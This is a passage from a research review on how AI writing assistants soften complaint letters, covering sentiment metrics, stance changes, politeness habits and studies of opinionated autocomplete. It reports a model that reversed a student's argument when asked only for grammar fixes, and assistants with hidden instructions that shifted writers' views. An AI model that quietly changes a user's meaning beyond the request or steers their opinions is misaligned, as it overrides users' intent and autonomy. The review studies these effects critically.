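> I am disappointed and concerned by this unfortunate delay, and I would be grateful for your help in finding a good solution.

Suppose that a simple word list marks "promises", "grateful", "help", "good" and "solution" as positive, and "broke", "disappointed", "concerned", "unfortunate" and "delay" as negative.

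| Measure | Tenant's version | Assistant's version | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | More positive |
| Negative words | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | More negative |
| Positive minus negative | 0 | 0 | None |
| Main emotion, as a reader might judge it | Anger | Mild disappointment | Much less angry |
| Deadline | Friday | None | Weaker |

The second letter is plainly less angry, yet its counts of positive and negative words are both more than double those of the first. The word list misses "fed up" because neither word is emotional on its own, and it counts "promises" as positive even though the tenant is complaining that the landlord broke them. A classifier that analyses whole sentences might detect the anger, but it would not detect that the Friday deadline was missing unless someone had trained it to look for deadlines.

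*Systematic Delineation of Media Polarity on COVID-19 Vaccines in Africa* explains that the program VADER reports separate shares of positive, negative and neutral wording as well as one combined score. The positive and negative shares can therefore both rise while the combined score stays the same. The tweet experiment and the essay experiment could both be right, because rewriting can add positive and negative words while making the text as a whole more neutral.

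Another problem is that denser prose could account for part of the 14.4% increase in emotional words, without any added feeling. Van Nuenen found that function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", fell by 8.4% as a share of the text. If they had made up half of each story, that fall alone would have raised the share of all other words, including emotional ones, by 8.4%, which is more than half of the increase. The true proportion depends on how many function words the stories contained.

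The effect of rewriting also depends on the starting text. An argumentative essay about cars contains little anger to remove, and a model that improves it may add judgements such as "responsible" or "significant". In general revisions, the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested used 57–90% more adjectives. An essay about road safety also contains words such as "crash" and "risk", which a word list may count as negative emotion even when they only name the subject. Tweets often start out angrier, so polishing them can remove more anger.

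These measures also make mistakes, some of them frequently. *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment* compared programs on Reddit comments about eczema drugs. VADER correctly labelled 38% of them as positive, neutral or negative, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4o correctly labelled 82%. But language models' ratings of intensity can differ sharply from people's. In *LLM-based annotation and token-augmented modeling for emotional tone classification*, a model labelled 46.3% of posts from online cancer support groups "very negative", compared with 11.1% in the original human labels. Merging "negative" with "very negative" closed part of the gap. Measuring only whether a letter is negative may therefore be more reliable than measuring how negative it is, but it would miss most softening, because a toned-down complaint is usually still negative.

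Human judgement isn't a fixed standard either. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* had five people label 801 tweets about public health measures, and they agreed only moderately. Among the same tweets, one program found 58 that opposed the measures, and another found 195.

Mistakes like these may affect the original and the rewrite unequally, which would make them matter more. Tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reports on a paper by Aysun Can Turetken and Markus Leippold, who had GPT-4o paraphrase sentences from the financial texts used to train FinBERT, a sentiment program. The program's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, although the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning. A change in score after rewriting can therefore come from the program misclassifying the new wording.

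### Losing "I" and "you"

The studies found that models remove pronouns. In the essays, the three models cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions. They cut 31–56% under the prompt that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal", although it asked only for a rewrite of similar length. In van Nuenen's stories, first-person pronouns fell by only 8.6%, perhaps because it is hard to tell a story about oneself without "I".

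Pronouns show who did what to whom. "You broke your promise, and I have had no heating for 23 days" identifies both the person responsible and the person who suffered. "The failure to complete the agreed repairs has caused considerable inconvenience" identifies neither, even though "failure" and "inconvenience" would raise its count of negative words. It also loses the force that Archer and Mills find in "you wronged me".

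A letter can lose pronouns without becoming weaker. "I feel that you broke your promise" is stronger without "I feel that", and a formal complaint can say "the landlord" throughout and still be clear about who is at fault. The "you" in the accusation is the pronoun to watch, but the published figures don't measure it separately, because Abdulhai and colleagues counted all pronouns together and van Nuenen counted only the first person.

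Other changes in the stories could also blur blame. Words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", became less common, while abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. "The flat is freezing because you never sent an engineer" might turn into "the ongoing heating situation", which leaves out the cause and who is responsible.

Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice reduced the overall size of the changes by 32% and the change in emotional words by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. This is a problem for complainants, who may tolerate an added adjective but need the accusation to stay in the letter. A more specific instruction, such as "keep every sentence that says what the landlord did", might work better, but van Nuenen tested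 only a general request.

### When the position changes

A model can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a student who concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to revise for grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Removing "perhaps" made the conclusion firmer, but the reason given for it now supported the opposite view.

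A different edit strengthened the writer's position. A student who favoured self-driving cars had listed several objections to them. GPT-5-mini reduced these to a brief concession and called further investment "the responsible course". The same kind of edit would make a complaint more one-sided and possibly more forceful, but it might also remove a concession the writer had made on purpose.

Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the models pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The examples fit this, but examples cannot show how often it happened. Their broader evidence comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, whereas the models moved them further and in the same direction. The researchers take this as a change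 in meaning. (A separate randomised trial in the same paper looks at the positions people take when they write with AI.)

Van Nuenen used the same embedding program on the stories and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and van Nuenen takes this as evidence that the models mostly changed style. Huber and Niklaus read samples of their rewritten texts and also thought the meaning had largely survived.

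Embeddings are a poor way to check whether rewriting has changed a text's stance, because a small edit can reverse a position. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in an essay changes so few words that the embedding would probably change very little. The same is true of removing a deadline such as "by Friday" from a long letter. To find such changes, a person or a suitably instructed program has to compare the claims and demands one by one.

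The safest instruction in these experiments was to correct the grammar with no other advice, which moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding measure. When the model also received the expert's comments, the shift rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. Those comments discussed the students' claims and evidence, so acting on them could require changing more than the grammar. A tenant who asks only for grammar corrections to a letter therefore runs a much smaller risk than one who adds "and make it more convincing", although even a small average shift can include a few serious changes.

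### How close the texts come to complaints

None of these collections consists of complaints to a landlord, company or public body. Some of the texts do share features with complaints.

| Study | Closest texts to a complaint | Models | When the models came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Echoes of authenticity* | Critical Amazon reviews | GPT-4 in the early version; several in the final paper | 2023 for GPT-4 |
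| Xu and colleagues | Angry posts about climate change | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 |
| Huber and Niklaus | Essays against a proposal | Mainly Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 2024 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Essays against self-driving cars | gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024–2025 |
| van Nuenen | Reddit posts by people unburdening themselves | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 |

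Of the texts in these collections, a bad product review is the closest to a complaint letter, since an unhappy customer says what went wrong and who is to blame. But the customer is writing mainly for other shoppers and need not ask for anything. The Reddit posts may describe real grievances, but they are addressed to strangers, so they are indirect complaints at most. A typical text in these collections doesn't address the person handling a complaint, set a deadline or threaten to go to the council, so the experiments cannot show whether an assistant would keep those features.

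The results also show no steady trend from older models to newer ones. Gpt-5-mini changed the essays more than the two competing models did, while GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, changed the stories least. The texts, prompts and measures all differed, and gpt-5-mini is a smaller model, so this does not show that OpenAI's models became more faithful. Still, the results mean that a complainant cannot predict how an assistant will treat a letter by knowing which company made the assistant.

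## Politeness and bluntness in messages that models write

The rewriting experiments all began with a text that a person had finished. When a model drafts the message, it also sets the tone, so its habits matter more. Researchers have studied those habits in feedback to acquaintances, office emails and rewrites of abusive messages. Most of these messages, like complaints, contain something unwelcome to the reader.

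### Feedback on a bad performance

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used scenarios in which someone who has just given a presentation or played a concert asks how it was. The person replying privately rates the performance from zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind, or both. A fourth version gives no goal.

In the first task, models chose from eight answers that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Most of the larger models made choices fairly similar to those of people who had taken the same test in an earlier study, and GPT-4o matched them best, with a correlation of 0.75. When the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about a performance rated zero hearts, people and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose "It wasn't terrible" over "It was bad". When the speaker wanted only to be informative,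 people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes still chose the softer answer.

Complainants are usually closer to that last case. For example, a tenant who says a repair "wasn't terrible" more or less tells the landlord that it worked.

Not every model was soft by default, however. When given no goal, seven of the eleven models gave answers closest to those they gave when told to be both informative and kind. GPT-4o's answers instead matched those it gave when told to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99.

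In the second task, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. Two other models labelled the wording with Brown and Levinson's categories, and Zhao and Hawkins corrected the labels by hand. In both groups, praise and friendliness increased with the number of hearts. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect phrasing, when they had good news to give, while the models kept more of it. The overall difference in strategies was small (0.023 on a measure that runs from 0 to at most 1), but it suggests that some of the models' hedging is a habit rather than a response to bad news. That habit could carry over into complaints, even when the writer has nothing to apologise for.

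Another 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's 66% of the time. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the speaker was supposed to be informative. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ reliably in their politeness strategies, so hedging doesn't seem to explain the preference. Zhao and Hawkins guess that people may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Somebody choosing between two drafts of a complaint to a landlord could easily do the same, even though the landlord is the one who has to act on it.

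### Emails from an imaginary HR department

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, built a game in which the player works in human resources at a fictional company and writes emails to solve awkward problems. There are five:

- refusing a new engineer a private office
- getting two feuding colleagues to finish an advert
- ordering a remote worker with a new baby back to the office
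- finding out why a long-serving employee is unhappy
- getting a sacked engineer to reflect on his mistakes before the company rehires him

GPT-4o plays the employees, and also judges whether each email achieved its aim.

The researchers analysed more than 600 emails written by people and models. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph from 1 to 7 for *empathy*, meaning how far the email tries to understand and accommodate the recipient, and for *formality*. Most of the models' emails were formal and empathetic. People's emails varied much more, and some were curt and casual, apparently because the player was annoyed at failing again. Human raters checked the scores on only four emails, so the scores are more useful for showing this broad pattern than for fine comparisons.

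Few emails by either people or models were formal but low in empathy, as a firm complaint would be. "Please repair the boiler by Friday. If it is still broken then, I will contact the council" is professional but makes no allowances for the landlord. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models do not naturally write without empathy, and that people may lack the skill to be uncompromising and professional at once. The game also gave players little reason to write this way. The instructions for refusing the private office, for instance, were to write a warm, professional email.

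When models rewrote people's emails to improve them, the results moved towards high empathy and high formality, and the emails furthest from that style changed most. One player told a remote worker that the company was "very rigid" and took no account of special circumstances. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version began by congratulating him on his newborn son, which raised the empathy score by five points. Another player told feuding colleagues that they would both be fired if they didn't work together. The rewrite opened with the advert's due date and some words of appreciation. That is probably better management, but in a complaint the same kind of edit would replace the writer's warning of consequences with thanks.

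The warmer emails did well in the game. People passed 23.5% of their attempts, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the two strongest models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 22%, did no better than people. Models also wrote longer emails, which the judge may have favored. When the researchers limited the models to the length of human emails, Kimi K2 passed 30% and Qwen 3 passed 14%. They report a human rate of 6% in that comparison, which is hard to explain because shortening the models' emails should not have affected the human ones.

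Messages often did best when a model rewrote a person's draft. Working alone, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed about 40% of attempts at the private-office task, but they passed nearly 100% when they started from a person's draft. When other models were the judges, the rewrites still beat what people wrote alone, but did not always beat what the model wrote alone. All these figures measure success with simulated employees, and a real engineer who wanted a private office might have been harder to satisfy.

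### Asking a model to be blunt

Nguyen and colleagues also asked Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite model-written emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. The model failed to do this, but more of its rewrites were curt and casual when the researchers gave it curt emails written by people as examples.

They then measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The model's own curt emails had a perplexity of about 2.4. Curt emails written by people had a perplexity of 39, which fell to 10.8 after the model had seen examples. Some of that gap reflects human writing in general, because people's other emails had a perplexity of 16.

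This is weaker evidence about complaints than it first appears. The human examples of curtness include "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem" and a death threat, neither of which would be useful in a tenant's complaint. Asking a model for a message that scores 1 out of 7 is also vaguer than asking it to "take out the thanks and give him until Friday", and results from one small model can't be generalized to all the others. Nguyen and colleagues do discuss complaints, though they tested neither of their suggestions. They say that very strong wording may be the only way for a customer to get through to a very bureaucratic company, and that a model's editing could help because people find such messages difficult.

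Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a closer test in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025). They collected 1,556 rude Chinese-language messages that expressed frustration, sarcasm or anger but not hatred of a group. The task was to remove the abuse and keep the emotion. In their example, a customer complains about a slow delivery, using words such as "trash" and "idiot". A keyword filter blocks the message. An over-polite rewrite gets through, but the service agent misreads it. A third version drops the insults and stays angry, so the agent understands the problem.

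The researchers had 17 models rewrite the messages and trained a classifier to sort the results.

| Model | Kept the emotion, lost the abuse | Too polite | Still abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 14.6% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.8% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| o1 | 56.8% | 4.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4% | 21.5% | 35.0% |

The 17 models each made between 4.8% and 21.5% of their rewrites too polite, but most more often left the abuse in. Models that made one of these mistakes less often tended to make the other more often. OpenAI's o1, for example, was rarely too polite but left well over a third of the messages abusive.

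While building the collection, Wang and colleagues instructed another model, Qwen-Max, to keep the emotion in its first drafts. Human annotators still had to correct 1,085 of the 1,567 drafts the team kept at that stage.

In a separate comparison, annotators chose the version that kept the emotion over the polite one in 79 of 100 pairs. They were asked which version better preserved what the user meant, which favoured the emotional one. Zhao and Hawkins asked a different question and found that people liked the models' replies. Complainants may therefore choose different drafts depending on whether they judge how a draft sounds or how well it says what they meant.

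### What colleagues do with a professional email

*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports a field experiment with real recipients. Over three weeks, 121 employees of six companies each sent some work emails unaided, some after GPT-5 had rewritten them in a playful tone, and some after it had rewritten them in a professional tone.

Across 16,880 emails, playful rewrites scored 0.068 higher for positive emotion than unaided emails, and professional rewrites scored 0.041 lower. Neither kind of rewriting directly affected whether recipients opened the email, or whether or how quickly they replied.

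Ben-Zion and Lazebnik nevertheless argue that AI editing affects behaviour through tone. When an employee's email was more positive than usual for that person, recipients were more likely to open and answer it, with an odds ratio of 3.32 for a reply. If that figure refers to a full point on the same scale, a fall of 0.041 would lower the odds of a reply by only about 5%, which might be too little to notice. The link may also not be causal. The researchers randomised the rewriting but not whether an email contained good news, which may explain both the positive tone and the response. Recipients also usually decide whether to open an email before reading most of it.

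For complaints, the lack of a direct effect is the more useful result, because it gives no sign that a professional tone makes people ignore a message, at least among colleagues, who mostly have to answer each other anyway. But a reply is only part of a complaint's practical force, since a landlord can answer promptly and still not send an engineer.

### When a model reads the complaint

An organisation might also use a model to sort or assess the complaints it receives. Nguyen and colleagues studied which emails models favour as readers. For each task in their game, several judge models compared 66 emails in pairs and chose the one they judged more likely to achieve the sender's goal. The researchers ranked the emails by each judge's choices, then examined those that two judges had placed at least 20 positions apart.

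Most of these disagreements were between a weaker model and a stronger one, and the stronger models tended to favour emails with more *tact*, which the researchers define as handling a situation without saying too much or causing problems later. For example, some weaker models approved of reminding the engineer who wanted a private office that his new salary was higher, but Gemini 3 Flash judged the reminder slightly condescending. Across the tasks, the emails that stronger models favoured averaged 4.27 out of 7 for tact, compared with 3.84 for those that weaker models favoured.

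Some of this gap comes from how the researchers defined tact. They wrote separate scoring rules for each task, and the rules for the private-office email give the lowest score to any mention of salary, which was one of the main things the judges disagreed about.

Tact is also different from politeness. Weaker and stronger judges both favoured polite emails, so politeness distinguished them much less than tact did. Tact does not always mean softness, either. Under the rules for the remote-worker task, blunt ultimatums that show no empathy lose marks, and stronger judges did favour the more tactful emails. In the task about feuding colleagues, however, a deadline imposed from outside counts as overstepping, and in the task about the sacked engineer, an apologetic tone counts as tactless and a stern one as tactful. Tact did not clearly distinguish the judges in either of these two tasks. Even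 so, three of the stronger models criticised the harsh language of one email to the sacked engineer, which included the phrase "final warning".

A model with these preferences might rate "Repair the boiler by Friday, or I will go to the council" as poor diplomacy. Whether that would hurt the tenant depends on the model's job. The judges in the game had to pick the email that would work best on an employee, whereas a model that handles complaints would more likely have to identify the problem and decide who should deal with it. If organisations asked models to rate complaints for quality, a blunt writer might get similar ratings from many of them, because larger judge models agreed with one another more than smaller ones did. Their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

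Models that act on a message may respond better to direct wording. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports tests of email agents, programs that search a mailbox and carry out tasks for its owner. In one set of tasks, the researchers reworded the owner's requests in different styles and measured the share of required actions the agents took. Indirect wording lowered that share by about 11 percentage points and formal wording by about 10. Emotionally charged wording made no reliable difference.

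A polishing assistant tends to make a letter more indirect and formal. "I would be grateful for your attention to this matter" could therefore score well with a model that grades letters but be misread by one that has to book an engineer. The comparison is loose, since the agents were following their own user's instructions and not a stranger's demands, but it is a reason to state the demand plainly, whatever the tone of the rest.

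### Why models write this way

The usual explanation is preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If the raters like gracious answers, the model should become more gracious. Zhao and Hawkins similarly suggest that training models to be "helpful and harmless" may have taught them to avoid imposing on people. To test this conjecture, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their preference training.

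Zhao and Hawkins tested four models in two versions each. The *base* version was trained only to continue text, while the *instruct* version was also trained to follow requests, which normally includes preference training. Their figures show how closely each version's answers with no stated goal matched its answers when the goal was to be kind or to be informative.

| Model | Match with "kind", base → instruct | Match with "informative", base → instruct |
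|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.19 → 0.10 | 0.83 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.55 |

If the extra training had simply made kindness the default, the match with "kind" should have risen. It rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely do the task, and fell for the other three models. The one direct comparison available therefore gives the usual explanation little support. Preference training could still be responsible, because it may also have changed how each model answers when told to be kind, and a choice among eight short phrases can't measure the hedges and thanks that models add to letters.

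People's 66% preference for model replies fits the explanation better, since raters who like such replies would reward them in training. But the replies people chose were not reliably more polite than the ones they rejected.

Training text may also contribute, because the business letters in it are full of phrases like "I would be grateful". Model size might matter too. In the Chinese-language experiment, the small Llama 3 8B was too polite more than twice as often as the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, whose rate was 8.3%. But DeepSeek-R1, also a very large model, was too polite nearly as often as Llama 3 8B.

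The prompt is the best-tested influence on how polite a model's writing is. Adding a few curt examples to it changed what Qwen 3 30B wrote without further training, so at least some of the politeness is a default that users can change. For example, a tenant could paste in a firm letter from a housing charity and ask the assistant to match its tone.

### What developers publish about editing

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and the most specific one on editing comes from Anthropic. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. They want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In their example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits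 to the content would go too far.

By the same reasoning, if a tenant asks for smoother prose, the revised letter should still include the Friday deadline. A request to make the letter "more professional" is harder to interpret, because the tenant might or might not consider the threat to call the council unprofessional. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to respect users' decisions about their own affairs even when it disagrees and has told them so. An assistant could therefore tell the tenant that the threat seems unwise, but it should not remove the threat without saying so.

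These are aims, and the document acknowledges that Claude may not always meet them. Before Anthropic published the document, Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise a student's writing only for grammar, and the model reversed the student's reasoning about self-driving cars.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says that most of it consists of guidelines that users and developers can override, and that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. A user should therefore be able to override a polite default by asking for bluntness. A writing app's developer could also set its own polite default, which the user might never see.

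Anthropic's document also says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A tenant's assistant that followed this principle could be courteous to the landlord but should not give him more time. The landlord's assistant would treat the tenant the same way. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to treat instructions inside an email that a user shares as information, not as commands. If the landlord shared an email from the tenant that said "Repair the boiler by Friday", his assistant would read it as a statement of what the tenant wants, and the landlord would still decide what to do.

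## Whether assistants change what writers say and think

A tenant can delete any softened sentence an assistant suggests, but will do so only if the sentence still looks wrong. In several experiments, researchers have tested whether suggestions change people's views as well as their wording. Participants wrote with an assistant, and the researchers then measured the opinions in the text or asked the writers for their views.

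### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 autocomplete assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. About a second and a half after the writer paused, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

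A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinions in the finished posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from those writing alone by 0.38, but people who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20. Most participants also did much of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% whole from the model.

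Everyone then answered a survey. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount. The assistants shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the posts by about 0.5, more than twice as much. If complaints worked the same way, writers might ask for less in their letters than they still want.

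Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's views before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. They also chose a topic on which they thought few people would have fixed views. More important for complaints, early tests showed that when a writer argued strongly for one side, GPT-3's suggestions followed the writer. To prevent this, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, an ordinary assistant might suggest another accusation after "You broke both promises."

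### Harder issues, and warnings that failed

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on more contentious questions in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Others read a list of the model's arguments first, then wrote without suggestions.

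The people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had written alone. That is about an eighth of the scale's range. A shift of that size could move someone who was unsure, but it would not turn a firm opponent of testing into a supporter.

Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own text. Timing may also have contributed, since one group read the arguments once before writing and the other saw them repeatedly while writing. Roughly 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. These users chose to refuse every suggestion, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing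 whole groups. Still, the result suggests that a tenant who rejects "at your earliest convenience" each time it appears could become a little more patient anyway.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which the 2023 study had not done. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal or a conservative slant, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. Again, participants who received suggestions shifted their opinions towards the slant of the suggestions, while those who wrote alone did not.

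Some participants in this experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. About three-quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A general notice that an assistant tends to be polite would so probably do little for a complainant. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear beside each biased suggestion, but the team has not shown that this works.

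Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something can make people believe it. People may change their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find its arguments easier to remember. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Someone writing a complaint could likewise start by writing down their demand and deadline. Even if this did not prevent a change of mind, they could check the letter against their notes.

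### How a suggestion gets into the text

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar opinionated assistant. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking at particular moments. The researchers also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three of these studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

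Many of the writers began checking whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought, and it was easy to agree. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another kept sentences because they did not contradict the argument. The writers felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later.

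A complaint could lose force in the same way without the assistant suggesting anything false. "I understand that engineers are busy at this time of year" isn't wrong, and a fair-minded tenant might accept it, but it gives the landlord an excuse he had not offered. The tenant would do better to ask whether the sentence helps get the boiler repaired.

The suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while users of the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. Some writers who disagreed with the assistant argued back, but on a subject it had introduced. A tenant who replies to the sentence about busy engineers with "I don't care how busy they are" makes the letter angrier, but also shifts part of it from the broken promises to the engineers' workload.

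Evaluating suggestions takes time. People with an AI assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone.

### More neutral essays among heavy users

Abdulhai and colleagues found in their essay-revision experiment that models altered finished drafts. They also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote essays answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 a GPT-4o mini chatbot, which could write as much of the essay as those participants wanted. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral.

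The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of essays had been neutral without a model, for example, about 51% would have been neutral with heavy use. Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion and contained about half as many pronouns.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. Abdulhai and colleagues classed 28 of the 55 people with access as light users because they had generated less than 40% of their text with the model. Some of them had refused to generate any. The other 27 were heavy users. The model may have made the heavy users' essays neutral, or people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model answer for them. The fair randomised comparison is between all 55 people with access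 and all 45 without, but the 68.9% figure is not based on that comparison.

The questionnaire before the task asked about writing and AI but not about money and happiness, so it did not record what users thought about the essay topic. Without that information, Abdulhai and colleagues cannot show, as they infer, that the generated essays failed to convey users' real views. The trial is good evidence that essays written largely by a model are more often neutral, but much weaker evidence that using a model changes a person's position.

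The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did, but they were about equally satisfied. A complainant might also recognise that a letter doesn't sound like them and send it anyway. Neutrality would also harm a complaint more than an essay. An essay on whether money brings happiness can sensibly answer that it does up to a point, but a tenant who finds fault on both sides in a letter no longer holds the landlord responsible.

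### Advice about tone in a negotiation

The assistants in these studies supplied words, but Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, studied one that gave advice and left the rewriting to the user. In two experiments, 763 and 769 people in the UK imagined negotiating with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time. Each wrote a one-sentence message about the shop's offers so far, then received advice to sound either more assertive, to get a better offer, or friendlier, to make a better impression.

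For half of the participants, a purpose-built classifier detected the tone of the message and usually recommended the opposite tone. The others received one of the two pieces of advice at random. When the advice was based on what they had written, 50–64% of people chose to change their message, depending on the experiment and the level of detail, compared with 36–40% of those who got random advice.

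Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people did not prefer friendly advice. Among those who received random advice, 40% in the first experiment changed their message when told to be assertive and 32% when told to be friendly. In the second experiment, the figures were 42% and 38%. Across all participants, the preference for assertive advice was statistically reliable only in the second experiment. The scenario told people that they would have to be tough negotiators, which may have made assertive advice more appealing. Even so, the results give no sign that users insist on softer wording, and a complainant might welcome an assistant that suggested a firmer demand.

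In a third study, 408 people took the role of the repair shop and rated messages from the first two studies, without knowing that an assistant had been involved. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Advice the writer had followed | What the reader rated | Original message | Revised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be friendlier (from the classifier) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
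| Be friendlier (random) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Be more assertive (from the classifier) | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Be more assertive (random) | Would make concessions | 5.16 | 4.19 |

Friendlier messages made a better impression, as expected, but assertive ones made readers less willing to concede. This contradicts van Kleef and colleagues' finding that sellers conceded more to an angry buyer. The main analysis tested concessions only for the assertive revisions, so it does not show that a friendlier message would have led to a better deal.

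The scenario may explain the contradiction. The shop had already made large concessions, so an irritated customer could seem ungrateful. No other shop in the area could do the repair, so the customer couldn't credibly threaten to leave, and anger without a credible threat also did poorly in Glikson and colleagues' last experiment. A tenant whose landlord has broken two promises is in a different position, especially if the council can intervene.

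The study also can't separate firmness from anger, because Hagedorn and Klinger measured negative tone by averaging ratings of irritation, anger and assertiveness. Participants wrote the revisions themselves, so someone told to sound assertive might have added a deadline or just sounded cross. The result is a reason to avoid sounding cross, but it provides little evidence about a calm letter that sets a date and names a consequence.

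### From a public question to a personal demand

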